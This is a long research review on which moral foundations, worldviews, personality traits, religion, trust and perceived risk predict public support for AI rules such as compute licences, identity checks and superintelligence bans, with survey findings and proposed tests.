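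The meaning of liberty matters for AI policy. Kirgis quotes a scene about liberty in which a man tells his fiancée that she must switch to his political party. Someone who finds this outrageous objects to one person bullying another, and might be happy for the government to license AI companies. Syed's master's thesis, *Two Concepts of Illiberty* (2025), divides liberty into economic and lifestyle kinds. Economic liberty seems more relevant to a compute licence, which restricts business, while lifestyle liberty seems more relevant to identity checks and surveillance, which affect private conduct.

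In a separate revision, *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023) introduced a second version of the questionnaire, based on data from 25 populations, that replaces fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a description of the people psychologists usually study.) Equality is a concern that people should be treated alike or end up with similar shares, and proportionality is a concern that they should get what they deserve, in reward or punishment. The new version therefore has six foundations, which do not include liberty.

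According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, people on the left put particular weight on care and equality, while the left and right both value proportionality. An argument that the companies creating the most danger should carry the heaviest duties might therefore appeal to people who would reject an argument about reducing inequality.

### From a moral concern to a view of a policy

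The questionnaire measures how strongly a person holds a concern. To predict their view of a policy, a researcher also has to know what they think the policy does. Take someone with a high care score who hears about a compute licence. The argument that this person will support it has five premises:

1. The person is more concerned than most about preventing suffering.
2. The person believes that very large training runs could produce models that hurt many people.
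3. The person believes that a licence would make this less likely.
4. The person doesn't expect the licence to cause even greater suffering, for example by delaying new medicines.
5. The resulting feeling of approval is strong enough to affect the answer to a survey question.

The questionnaire covers only the first premise. A person who doubts the second or third has no care-based reason to support the licence. If the fourth is false, the same concern for suffering becomes a reason to oppose it.

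The table below applies this reasoning to four measures, with liberty included and fairness split in two. **The entries are derived from the theory and are not findings.** Each gives the belief that would turn a strong concern into support or opposition.

| Concern | Compute licence | Identity checks on AI users | AI-assisted population surveillance | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
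| Care | For, if it prevents dangerous models; against, if it delays medicines | For, if it stops attackers; against, if leaked data endangers vulnerable people | For, if it protects victims of crime; against, if it harms people it misidentifies | For, if superintelligence could kill people; against, if it would cure diseases |
| Equality | For, if it restrains the richest firms; against, if only they can afford to comply | For, if everyone faces the same check; against, if people without documents lose access | For, if it is less biased than police officers; against, if its errors fall mainly on some groups | For, if it stops a few firms gaining control; against, if poorer people lose the benefits |
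| Proportionality | For, if duties rise with danger; against, if it penalises success | For, if it makes offenders answerable; against, if the innocent carry the burden | For, if it catches offenders; against, if it watches people who have done nothing | For, if developers gamble with other people's lives; against, if it punishes harmless work |
| Loyalty | For, if it protects the country; against, if it helps foreign rivals | For, if it keeps out foreign enemies; against, if it treats fellow citizens as suspects | For, if it targets outsiders; against, if it targets one's own group | For, if the group is humanity; against, if it is a nation in a race |
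| Authority | For, if the regulator seems legitimate; against, if it seems to overstep | For, if a respected body requires it; against, if the order seems illegitimate | For, if the police seem legitimate; against, if the government does not | For, if AI would undermine human institutions; against, if respected leaders oppose the ban |
| Purity | For, if large models seem unnatural; otherwise unclear | Unclear | For, if it deters indecency; against, if scanning bodies seems degrading | For, if building it means "playing God"; against, if it promises to rid people of disease |
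| Liberty | Against, if the state is the threat; for, if AI companies are | Against, if anonymity protects freedom; for, if checks replace closer monitoring | Against, if being watched restricts people; for, if crime restricts them more | Against, if it restricts research; for, if superintelligence would control people |

Nearly every row contains reasons on both sides, but some are more convincing than others. For liberty, the reasons against identity checks and population surveillance seem much stronger than the reasons for them, since both measures restrict or expose the respondent. Liberty is harder to apply to a compute licence, because few respondents will ever need one.

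Purity's clearest prediction is support for a superintelligence ban. Haidt and Joseph describe a conservative aversion to "playing God" and discuss the bioethicist Leon Kass, who argued against human cloning partly because of the repugnance it provokes. Creating a mind greater than a human one could well provoke a similar reaction. But people could also support the ban just because they fear a superintelligence would kill them, so support alone wouldn't show that purity was involved. The other predictions in the purity row are mostly guesswork.

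The effect of loyalty depends largely on which group a person has in mind. Zakharin and Bates found that the questionnaire's loyalty questions divide into loyalty to country and loyalty to clan, and neither covers humanity as a whole. Loyalty to country should increase support for identity checks aimed at foreign adversaries, but it could reduce support for a superintelligence ban if people think other countries would ignore the ban.

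People who score high on proportionality should show a larger gap in support between high-threshold licences and identity checks than people who score low. Such a licence burdens the few companies creating the risk, while identity checks burden many customers who have done nothing wrong. A test of this prediction would also have to record who people think poses the danger.

### Whose authority?

People who value authority may not support all four measures, even though each requires obeying a government, because they usually respect particular authorities rather than authority in general. A conservative who defers to the police and the armed forces may see a new technology regulator as government intrusion. The same person might accept the regulator under a president they voted for and reject it under the next one.

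Someone with a low authority score may not object to coercion. Syed, reviewing earlier work, describes right-wing authoritarians as supporters of hierarchies they consider legitimate. Left-wing authoritarians oppose established hierarchies but are also willing to restrict individual freedom for their moral goals. A left-wing authoritarian could therefore score low on authority and still favour severe restrictions on AI companies, which they may see as the established hierarchy.

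Respect for authority can also extend to companies. Haidt and Joseph list bosses among the modern triggers of respect for hierarchy, and some people may defer to the head of a successful AI laboratory more readily than to an official. Deference to business and deference to government both favour licensing when a laboratory head calls for it, as Sam Altman did in 2023, but they conflict when the head opposes it.

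A researcher could test this by describing the same licence to all respondents but randomly varying who issues it, such as a federal agency, the armed forces or an international body. If the authority foundation works as the theory suggests, scores on it should predict support best when respondents regard the issuer as legitimate.

### Predictions that could fail

A table with reasons on both sides can fit almost any result, which is a weakness. If care predicts support for a licence, researchers can conclude that people who value care were thinking of disasters, and if it predicts opposition, that they were thinking of medicines. The predictions become testable only if researchers measure the relevant belief separately, or change it by experiment, and state in advance which belief should lead to which answer.

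This version of the theory then predicts an interaction. Higher care scores should go with more support for a licence among people who think it mainly prevents disasters, and less support among people who think it mainly delays medicines. If the relationship is the same in both groups, this version is wrong.

Ignoring the belief could hide a real effect. Suppose people rate a licence from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Among those who think it prevents disasters, each extra standard deviation of care raises the rating by 10 points. Among those who think it delays medicines, it lowers the rating by 10 points. If 60% of people are in the first group and care scores are distributed alike in both, the average effect is

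0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.

That corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, or 1% of the variance, even though care has a sizeable effect on everyone. If the groups were the same size, the correlation would be zero. So a weak correlation between care and support doesn't show whether care matters. Finding out requires measuring beliefs separately.

Comparing the parties cannot replace this test. Democrats and Republicans supported required safety tests equally in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey. Moral foundations may have little to do with support for such a rule, or Democrats may have supported it mainly out of care and Republicans partly out of loyalty or respect for order. Party affiliation alone cannot show which explanation is right, because each party contains people with very different foundation scores.

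### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to relate people's moral foundation scores to their support for AI regulation, compute licensing or a superintelligence ban. Much less research exists on the last two. The literature on surveillance is larger and more scattered, so a little-known study may have tested whether foundation scores predict support for AI surveillance. For now, the table is based only on the theory.

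The closest experiments concern arguments for using AI, not rules about it. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that emphasising different moral foundations changed liberals' support for AI but not conservatives'. In a follow-up, 200 conservatives each read one of two short texts in favour of AI in healthcare. One appealed to fairness and care, arguing that AI would make good treatment more equally available. The other appealed to purity, tradition and loyalty, arguing that AI would reduce the number of diseased Americans, that innovation is the American way and that keeping the nation healthy is a patriotic duty.

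The second text shows how easily someone can argue for AI by appealing to purity and loyalty, although the theory might suggest that conservatives would find AI unnatural or disruptive. But the researchers varied the arguments and grouped participants by political identity. They didn't test whether people with high purity scores respond differently from people with low ones. People can also support medical AI and still want it strictly regulated.

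Religion is a rough guide to how purity might work, since the questionnaire asks about God's approval. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that more religious members of the public were more supportive of regulating and banning AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can feel or perceive things. This fits the "playing God" prediction. But more religious AI researchers were more likely to agree that governments should encourage developing such systems. Religion is also correlated with many things besides purity, and banning AI that can feel is different from banning AI that is smarter than people.

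Two other projects apply the theory to attitudes towards particular kinds of AI. *Born to Fear the Machine?*, a twin study, uses it to examine negative attitudes to AI agents. *Emotional AI in education and toys*, a survey in Japan, combines it with a standard model of technology acceptance to study AI that responds to people's emotions. Neither project directly tests support for governance, since a parent could refuse to buy an emotion-reading toy without wanting the government to restrict it.

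Some studies examine the moral qualities of AI itself rather than people's moral foundations. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) aims to predict the acceptability of many AI uses based on five qualities, namely risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. Risk and benefit resemble the beliefs that determine whether care leads people to support or oppose an application, and unnaturalness is close to purity. These qualities are meant to explain why some applications are more acceptable than others, whereas foundation scores are meant to explain why people disagree about the same application. A full test of the table would need data on both the five qualities and people's foundation scores.

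Political ideology, which correlates with foundation scores in the United States, also provides indirect evidence. In a survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no significant relationship between ideology and agreement that AI requires regulation. This counts somewhat against the idea that either the individualizing or the binding foundations dominate views of regulation in general, though opposing effects of several foundations could have cancelled out. The result provides little evidence about views of licences or identity checks.

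Survey questions that could test the superintelligence predictions already exist. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people to rate their agreement with banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, with a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, and with a global ban on developing sentience in robots or AI. The researchers averaged the three answers into a single score. It would be better to analyse them separately when testing moral foundations, because purity might predict opposition to sentient machines much more strongly than opposition to large data centres.

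## Which values, traits and beliefs predict support for regulating AI

Nobody appears to have tested whether moral foundations predict support for AI rules, but researchers have tested cultural worldviews, personality, religion, trust in institutions and perceived risk. Perceived risk, meaning how likely and how serious a person believes the harms of AI are, was by far the strongest predictor in an American survey about slowing or banning AI. Personality hardly mattered in a very large survey from New Zealand. It is less clear whether perceived risk is an alternative explanation to values or partly a product of them.

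These studies asked about regulation in general, about legal requirements, or about slowing and banning AI. None asked about compute licences or identity checks.

### Cultural worldviews

A cultural worldview is a general view of how society should be ordered. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that these worldviews shape which dangers people take seriously, and the legal scholar Dan Kahan later developed survey scales to measure them. One scale measures individualism, the view that people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society. Another measures egalitarianism, a preference for more equality between groups that differ in race, gender, wealth or power. In Kahan's account, people who share a worldview come to feel the same way about a technology, and that feeling biases how they take in new evidence.

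O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) applied these scales to AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* In April and May 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT's release, they surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students finishing an AI course at Georgia Tech. They call the students experts, although only about 12% of the students said they worked directly in AI.

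Respondents rated four statements for each worldview and four for each of two other values, risk aversion (a dislike of risks in everyday life) and techno-scepticism (discomfort with new technology and suspicion of its developers). One techno-scepticism statement was that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable". Respondents then read a short definition of AI, with examples such as blocking spam and diagnosing disease, and said on five-point scales whether AI should be used, carefully managed, and regulated by the government. The last question did not specify a kind of regulation, so respondents could have had anything in mind, including rules about spam filters.

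O'Shaughnessy's team analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together after the researchers have decided which variables may affect which. In this model, demographic characteristics and the four values can affect how much people expect AI to benefit them and society, and all of these can affect support for using, managing and regulating AI. The model excludes effects in the other direction, such as opinions about regulation changing the benefits people expect, or either of these changing their values.

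That assumption is reasonable for individualism, since few people in 2021 can have thought about AI enough to change their view of society. It is less safe for techno-scepticism, which in some people may come partly from what they have heard about AI. The researchers asked about values before mentioning AI, which kept the AI questions from influencing those answers, but opinions about AI that respondents already held could still have affected them.

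The full model accounted for 20.1% of the variance in support for government regulation, compared with 8.4% when the paths from the four values were removed. For careful management, the figures were 23.5% and 9.0%. Including the values therefore added 11.7 percentage points to the model of regulation, more than the 8.4% that demographics, political orientation and expected benefit accounted for without them.

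Even the full model would predict any one person's opinion poorly. If support ran from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, the model's errors would have a standard deviation of about 17.9 points, compared with 19.1 for the version without values.

The 11.7 points also cover all four values together, so they can't be credited to individualism and egalitarianism alone. Techno-scepticism may account for a good part of them. Mansell, Beyer and colleagues argue in *Political Preferences and Support for Artificial Intelligence* that measures of technological optimism are tautological as explanations of support for AI, because they explain a liking for one technology by a liking for technology in general. The objection has less force for regulation, since someone can think technology is out of control and still not want the government to step in. It still applies in part, because agreeing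 that technology is "unmanageable" is close to saying that somebody ought to manage it.

The wording of the worldview scales is a further problem. In small pilot surveys, a version that mixed statements for and against each worldview gave unreliable scores, so the researchers kept only the statements in favour. Some people agree with almost any survey statement. They would score high on every value and also tend to say they support using, managing and regulating AI, which would make values look like better predictors than they are.

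This habit of agreeing with survey statements might explain some odd results. Risk-averse people were more supportive of using AI. Individualism and egalitarianism both predicted that people would expect to benefit from AI, although egalitarians have tended to be sceptical in research on other technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest instead that egalitarians may see automated systems as a check on unfair hierarchies. They found only minor differences when they repeated the analysis without the least attentive respondents, which is somewhat reassuring, but attentive people can also agree too readily.

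### Wary of AI and wary of regulating it

Conservatives in the 2021 survey expected less benefit from AI than liberals did, and were less supportive of both its use and government regulation of it. The same was true of older respondents. People who had higher incomes, worked in analytical jobs or lived in cities expected more personal benefit, were more supportive of the use of AI, and were more likely to want it carefully managed and regulated.

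Conservatives disliked AI more but did not want more regulation, so support for regulation is not simply dislike of AI. They seem to have considered AI a problem but doubted that the government was a good remedy. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues similarly conclude that support for AI governance has more to do with broad preferences about regulation, which political orientation and individualism reflect, than with the benefits people expect.

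People who expected more benefit from AI were much more likely to support using it, but removing the paths from expected benefit to the support questions lowered the variance the model explained in support for regulation only from 20.1% to 19.0%. An advertising campaign about the usefulness of AI might therefore attract customers without changing how many people want the industry regulated.

The master's students were 1.17 points more supportive of using AI than the public on the five-point scale, but the two groups differed by only 0.02 points on government regulation. This small difference could reflect opposing influences. The students were less conservative and less individualistic than the public, which might raise their support for regulation, but they were also less techno-sceptical, which might lower it. Their sample was too small for the researchers to fit the full model and test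 this.

The students distinguished between applications much more than the public did. They were much more likely to favour government regulation of autonomous weapons and of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will occur. Conservatives and older people among the public, who were generally warier of AI, were more supportive than others of using it for those two purposes. Their wariness may weaken when the police or the armed forces are using the technology.

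These findings describe 2021, and the political pattern has not been consistent since. Polls in 2026 show different results on which American party more strongly supports regulating AI, and a survey in seven countries found no significant relationship between ideology and agreement that AI requires regulation. This may be because AI regulation was an abstract idea in 2021, so people relied on their general opinion of government, whereas by 2026 many more of them had an opinion of AI.

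### Personality and religion

Between late 2018 and mid-2019, 47,951 adults in New Zealand rated their support for "strict regulation limiting the development and use" of AI on a seven-point scale. They also completed a short questionnaire on six personality traits. The table gives standardized coefficients from a single regression.

| Characteristic | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Being female | 0.108 |
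| Age | 0.078 |
| Being religious | 0.067 |
| Living in a poorer area | 0.059 |
| Agreeableness (warmth and concern for others) | 0.058 |
| Openness to experience (liking for novelty) | −0.050 |
| Neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood) | 0.024 |
| Honesty–humility (reluctance to exploit others or claim special status) | 0.022 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.015 |
| Extraversion | −0.002 |

On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 20, someone one standard deviation more agreeable than average would be about 1.2 points more supportive. The sample of nearly 48,000 respondents was so large that even a coefficient of 0.022 passed a strict test of statistical significance, but a difference that small is of little use to anyone designing or campaigning for a policy. The six traits together accounted for 1.6% of the variance, and traits and demographics together for just over 5%.

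The directions of these relationships are plausible. Anxious people may find AI more frightening, and agreeable people may worry about what it could do to others. Agreeableness overlaps somewhat with the care foundation, which is a modest reason to expect care to be weakly related, on average, to support for strict regulation too. Neither education nor how secure people felt in their jobs made a clear difference, which counts against the idea that people wanted strict rules mainly because they feared for their own jobs. But the survey was done before most people had used a chatbot, and it didn't define "Artificial Intelligence" for respondents.

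Religious people were also more supportive of strict regulation. The regression controlled for age, parenthood and several other characteristics, so the difference isn't simply due to religious people being older. It could reflect a concern with purity, respect for tradition or distrust of technology companies, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

In the May 2024 American survey behind *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, support depended heavily on the strength of the measure. Among the public, 66% wanted immediate government regulation of AI that can feel or perceive things, while 31% wanted governments to ban it and 41% opposed a ban. Each of the 825 respondents rated a random half of the statements, so each of these percentages is based on roughly 400 people. AI researchers were more reluctant. They split 41% to 40% on immediate regulation, and 66% opposed a ban.

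### Perceived risk and trust

The best evidence on perceived risk comes from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which uses a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. One score combined three statements about slowing AI development: support for public campaigns to slow it, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation (reverse-scored). A second score averaged answers about bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient machines. The average was 4.8 for slowing and 4.7 for banning, slightly above the midpoint of 4.

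The question about data centres comes closest to compute licensing, because the proposed ban would limit AI through the hardware that trains it. Its average was 4.6, about the same as for the other two bans. But the ban would be worldwide, and someone who rejects that might accept licensing.

The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that robots or AIs may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations. They also measured trust in governments, in AI companies, and in AI technologies such as chatbots. They then added the predictors in stages.

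| Predictors in the model | Variance explained: slowing AI | Variance explained: banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI | 8% | 6% |
| The same, plus trust | 28% | 20% |
| The same, plus trust and perceived risk | 46% | 46% |

In the final model, one extra standard deviation of perceived risk went with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for banning advanced AI. Trust in AI technologies had the largest coefficients of the trust measures, at −0.18 for slowing AI and −0.16 for banning advanced AI.

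Trust may be less important than the order of the stages makes it look, because any variance explained by both an earlier and a later predictor is attributed to the earlier one. Perceived risk alone explained 36% of the variance in support for slowing AI (r = 0.60) and 41% in support for bans (r = 0.64). If it had entered first, all the other predictors together would have added only about 10 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

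Part of this strength probably comes from the method. Respondents answered the questions about risk and policy in one survey, often on the same scale of agreement, and the belief that AI may harm future generations is similar to the belief that it should slow down. In a check for this kind of bias, a single factor explained 37% of the variance in the key questions, below the conventional limit of 50%, but the researchers treat this result as only suggestive. Averaging several answers also strengthens the measured relationship by removing some random error. The 46% is therefore not directly comparable with the 20% from 2021, which came from a single question about regulation.

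The researchers conclude that people with more trust in government favour regulation, but the evidence is mixed. The simple correlation between trusting governments and wanting to slow AI down was −0.28, so people who trusted governments more were on average less keen to slow AI. In the regression without perceived risk, the coefficient for the same trust question was positive, at 0.09.

Both numbers are right. People who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI technologies (0.62), and those two kinds of trust went with less support for slowing AI, with coefficients of −0.21 and −0.38. If the demographic predictors are left aside, the correlation should be about

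0.09 − 0.21 × 0.68 − 0.38 × 0.62 ≈ −0.29.

Trust in government predicts more support for slowing AI only when trust in companies and technology is held constant. A campaign for a slowdown would therefore be mistaken to look for supporters among the most trusting citizens.

The researchers' main measure of trust in government combined that question with two others about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. In the model that included perceived risk, the combined measure had a coefficient of 0.16 for slowing AI, twice that of the single question. Believing that regulation can work may matter more than trusting the people who would carry it out. That belief is also a premise of the care-based argument for a licence.

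Political orientation played only a small role. Conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans (coefficient 0.11) but no different on slowing AI. The coefficient for bans was 0.10 after the researchers added trust to the model, and it fell to 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, after they added perceived risk.

This seems to contradict the 2021 survey, in which conservatives were less favourable to regulation, but the questions differed. Two of the three statements about slowing AI mentioned government regulation, while the statements about bans did not mention government. A conservative might well support banning a dangerous technology but dislike having an agency supervise it. Conservatives' lean towards bans either did not last or did not extend to other wordings, since in June 2026 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose a temporary ban over no regulation.

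### Fear of losing control in Germany

In a German telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over in June 2023, fear of AI was strongly related to how strict people wanted the rules to be, but only very weakly related to whether they wanted rules at all. Ninety percent said there should be legal requirements for AI (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025, *Understanding support for AI regulation*).

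The researchers used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable's probabilities depend directly only on the variables that point to it. A search procedure looked for the arrows that best fitted the data, but the researchers ruled some out in advance. They allowed arrows from age, education and voting intention to beliefs about AI, but not from beliefs about AI to voting intention.

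Voting intention and views of the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, were among the variables that predicted support for legal requirements.

| Group | Wanted legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|
| Thought the EU rules were not strict enough | 93% |
| Thought the EU rules were appropriate | 92% |
| Thought the EU rules were too strict | 73% |
| Intended to vote for the left | 94% |
| Intended to vote for the right | 88% |
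| Other, including non-voters | 84% |

Among people who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. In the network, this fear affects support for legal requirements through people's view of the EU rules. Combining the published probabilities along that path gives 91% support among the most fearful and 88% among the least fearful.

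The gap is small because fear mostly separates people who think the rules are too weak from people who think they are about right, and both groups want rules. They would therefore answer a yes-or-no question about legal requirements in much the same way, and fear would have looked almost irrelevant if the survey had asked only that question.

Cremaschi and colleagues report that people's view of the EU rules accounts for 32.9% of the variance in support, but this figure isn't comparable to the American results for perceived risk. It probably describes variation in the network's predictions, which is much smaller than the variation between real people. The size of each group and its level of support imply that this view accounts for only about 4.5% of the variance in people's yes-or-no answers.

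The researchers also fitted separate networks to people who saw AI as a risk and people who saw it as an opportunity, counting anyone who answered "both" in each group. An arrow ran directly from voting intention to support for legal requirements in the first network but not in the second. Politics may matter more to people who are already worried. But the missing arrow means only that the data did not justify including one, and the two could still be related.

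### Whether values come before perceived risk

Two main explanations could account for the correlation between values, perceived risk and support for AI rules. One is that values shape perceived risk. For example, someone who objects to the power of large companies is more inclined to believe that their products are dangerous, and wants regulation for that reason. The other is that people come to believe AI is dangerous through news, experience or argument, and this belief makes them want rules regardless of their values. Values would then correlate with support only because something else, such as age or choice of news, influences both values and perceived risk.

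These accounts can predict exactly the same survey results. In the invented example below, all effects are in standard deviations.

| | Values shape perceived risk | Perceived risk acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the value and perceived risk | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between perceived risk and support | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between the value and support | 0.24 | 0.24 |
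| Coefficient for the value when perceived risk stays fixed | 0 | 0 |
| Change in support if perceived risk rises by 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Change in support if the value rises by 1 | 0.24 | 0 |

Under both accounts, the value's correlation with support is the product of the other two correlations, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A cross-sectional survey, which questions each person once, can fill in only the first four rows, and these are the same for both accounts. An experiment that changed perceived risk would fill in the fifth row, which is also the same. The accounts differ only in the last row, and researchers can't easily test it because they would have to change people's values.

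Controlling for perceived risk cannot show that values are irrelevant, because if values affect support through perceived risk, holding risk fixed removes that effect. In the 2023 survey, the coefficient for conservatism fell from 0.10 to 0.04 after this control was added. That fall would be expected if conservatives supported bans because their values made AI seem more dangerous, or if they were more worried for reasons unrelated to their values.

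O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that models with different causal paths could fit their data equally well, so the case for their own model rests mainly on theory. In the German study, voting intention comes before beliefs about AI partly because the researchers required that order, as they acknowledge. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* analyzes trust and risk but leaves questions of cause to future experiments.

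A third possibility, which follows from Haidt's model of moral judgement, is that people first disapprove of AI and then come to believe it is dangerous. If so, evidence that AI is safe would change few minds. Research on moral conviction could address whether people oppose AI on moral grounds in this way.

The two main accounts also haven't been tested together on the same data. The 2021 survey measured worldviews but not the perceived risk of AI, for which techno-scepticism is only a rough substitute. The 2023 survey measured perceived risk, but its only measure of worldview was a liberal-to-conservative scale. *Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) comes closer to connecting the two accounts, though it explains concern about AI rather than support for any rule. In its large survey of American adults, concern varied with general trust in science, experience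 of using language models, and whether people preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. A general preference for caution looks like the kind of value that could shape perceived risk, while experience with a chatbot fits the second account better.

Perceived risk seems less likely to explain support for government regulation on its own than in combination with opinions of government. Risk alone does not easily explain why conservatives in 2021, who saw less to gain from AI, still did not want the government to regulate it. Believing that governments are able to regulate AI also seems to matter. Perceived risk may explain why people want something done about AI, while their opinions of government help determine whether they want officials to do it. Perceived risk could explain most of the support for a ban that does not mention who would enforce it.

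Following the same people over several years would give better evidence. If their values predicted later increases in perceived risk, but perceived risk did not predict later changes in values, that would strengthen the case that values shape perceived risk. An unmeasured factor could still influence both.

An experiment could test Kahan's more specific claim that values affect how people take in evidence. Researchers would measure participants' worldviews, then show a random half of them a report of a serious AI accident. If Kahan is right, the report should raise perceived risk more in some worldview groups than in others, and a real accident could then widen disagreement over AI rules. If the increase is the same in every group, the claim is wrong for AI, although values might still explain why some groups were more worried to begin with.

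## Moral conviction against AI, and whether it becomes support for rules

If Haidt's model of moral judgement is right, some people disapprove of AI first and find their reasons afterwards. Psychologists have looked for such people by asking opponents of AI whether good results would change their minds. Most opponents in American samples say no. But the questions were about uses of AI, such as making art. No published study appears to show whether people with these convictions want the government to license or monitor AI companies.

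### What makes a conviction moral

A moral conviction is an attitude based on beliefs about right and wrong, rather than on taste or a weighing of benefits and drawbacks. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from an attitude that is merely strong. People see their moral convictions as objectively and universally true, and authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on these convictions.

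A person can detest AI-written emails the way others detest a style of music, without thinking the senders do anything wrong. Moral conviction also differs from perceived risk, which is a belief about what AI will do. Someone who expects AI to cause a disaster may see this as an engineering problem and stop worrying once engineers solve it. Someone else may think AI companions are harmless and still consider it wrong to sell them to lonely people. Friis and Riley make a similar distinction in a working paper on AI in the labour market, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. The working paper's title contrasts resistance based on "performance" with resistance based on "principle".

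Moral foundations are general concerns that a person brings to many issues, whereas a moral conviction belongs to one attitude. A person with a high care score may have no moral view of AI. In *Values in Context*, Teas, Hanson and colleagues measured the two separately in five studies with 3,327 participants to see whether the connection between them depends on political orientation.

### How researchers test for it

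The simplest way to test for moral conviction is to ask people how far their position reflects their sense of right and wrong. Answers vary widely, even on abortion and taxation, so researchers can't assume that a political topic is a moral one for everyone. But people may call a view moral because that sounds better than calling it a preference.

Other tests measure features that a moral conviction should have. People show consequence insensitivity when they say that better outcomes would not change their opposition. Quantity insensitivity is the view that a little of something is as wrong as a lot of it. Universalism is the view that something is wrong everywhere, even where people accept it. Someone who opposes AI art in all three ways would object to a single harmless picture, in any country, however much pleasure it gave.

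The consequence test relies on people to predict their own reactions, and their predictions may be wrong. A parent who says that no benefit could justify medical diagnosis by AI may reconsider when their child is ill and the AI is right more often than the doctor. Respondents give up nothing by saying "never" in a survey, and they may say it to stress how strongly they feel. They may also refuse to believe the premise. If a question asks them to imagine an AI companion that harms nobody, some will answer about the companions they expect to exist. Their answers would look like moral conviction but come from perceived risk.

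Following people over time avoids some of these problems. Luttrell and Togans (2021) examined whether moralized attitudes are more stable than others. Their combined analysis supported the idea, but the effect seemed to vary by topic, so a result for one issue may not apply to AI. An attitude can also be stable because nothing has challenged it, so stability alone doesn't show resistance to evidence.

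Some moral views of AI change with information. A neuroaesthetics researcher writes in Scientific American that people become less morally comfortable with AI art as they learn more about the data, training and prompting behind it. This suggests that a moral conviction can depend on facts about how the art was made. The finding is still compatible with consequence insensitivity, because the participants didn't learn what good or harm the art did.

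### The moralization of AI

The most direct evidence comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Côté and colleagues, 2026). The notes to the podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht* list it as a manuscript under review. The paper's latest version has four parts.

In the first, the researchers measured moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024, drawn from a large collection of American media. AI headlines were about as moralized as those on genetically modified food and vaccines, two technologies with a long history of moral opposition. Moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

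The headlines are evidence about news coverage. Editors choose the wording, and a headline that calls AI "evil" may be quoting someone most readers find ridiculous. The headline analysis is the only one of the paper's four parts that tracks moralization over several years, so the surveys don't establish that the public came to see AI in more moral terms after ChatGPT.

The second and third parts surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI, depending on the use. Most opponents gave answers showing consequence insensitivity, quantity insensitivity and universalism.

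The share of all Americans with such views is much smaller than "most opponents" might suggest. If a bare majority of opponents were consequence insensitive for every use, they would make up about 3% of the public for the least opposed use and about 22% for the most opposed. Inzlicht, one of the paper's authors, calls the moralizers a minority in his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*

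Opponents who disregard risks and benefits may not be a majority for every use of AI, either. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, with only two studies, reported that they were a majority for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the remaining application.

The researchers then fitted a structural equation model to the answers about different uses. A single latent factor, an unmeasured quantity estimated from the pattern of answers, described moralization better than separate factors for each use. This means that people who moralized AI art also tended to moralize AI in law. In written explanations, moralizers usually gave practical reasons for their opposition.

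In the last part, participants from the earlier surveys returned 75 or 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. Each extra standard deviation of moralization in the earlier survey went with 42% less use of AI. This is the strongest of the four results because it links survey answers to later behavior in which people gave up a benefit. The 42% is a relative figure, so it could describe a fall from 50% to 29% or from 10% to 5.8%. Participants who expected the AI to grade badly would also have avoided it, whatever their moral views.

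### Whether intuition comes first

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues interpret the single factor as a general moral sentiment, not a set of judgements about the risks and benefits of each use. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* went further, concluding that the results support the idea that moral intuitions come first and guide later reasoning. On this view, the practical reasons people write down defend a judgement they have already made, like the lawyer's case in Haidt's comparison, and answering them one by one will persuade few opponents.

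The single factor is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. A general distrust of technology companies, a general belief that AI is dangerous, or a habit of agreeing with survey statements would also make people's answers about art, law and companions rise and fall together. The model shows that the answers have something in common, but the researchers have to interpret what that is.

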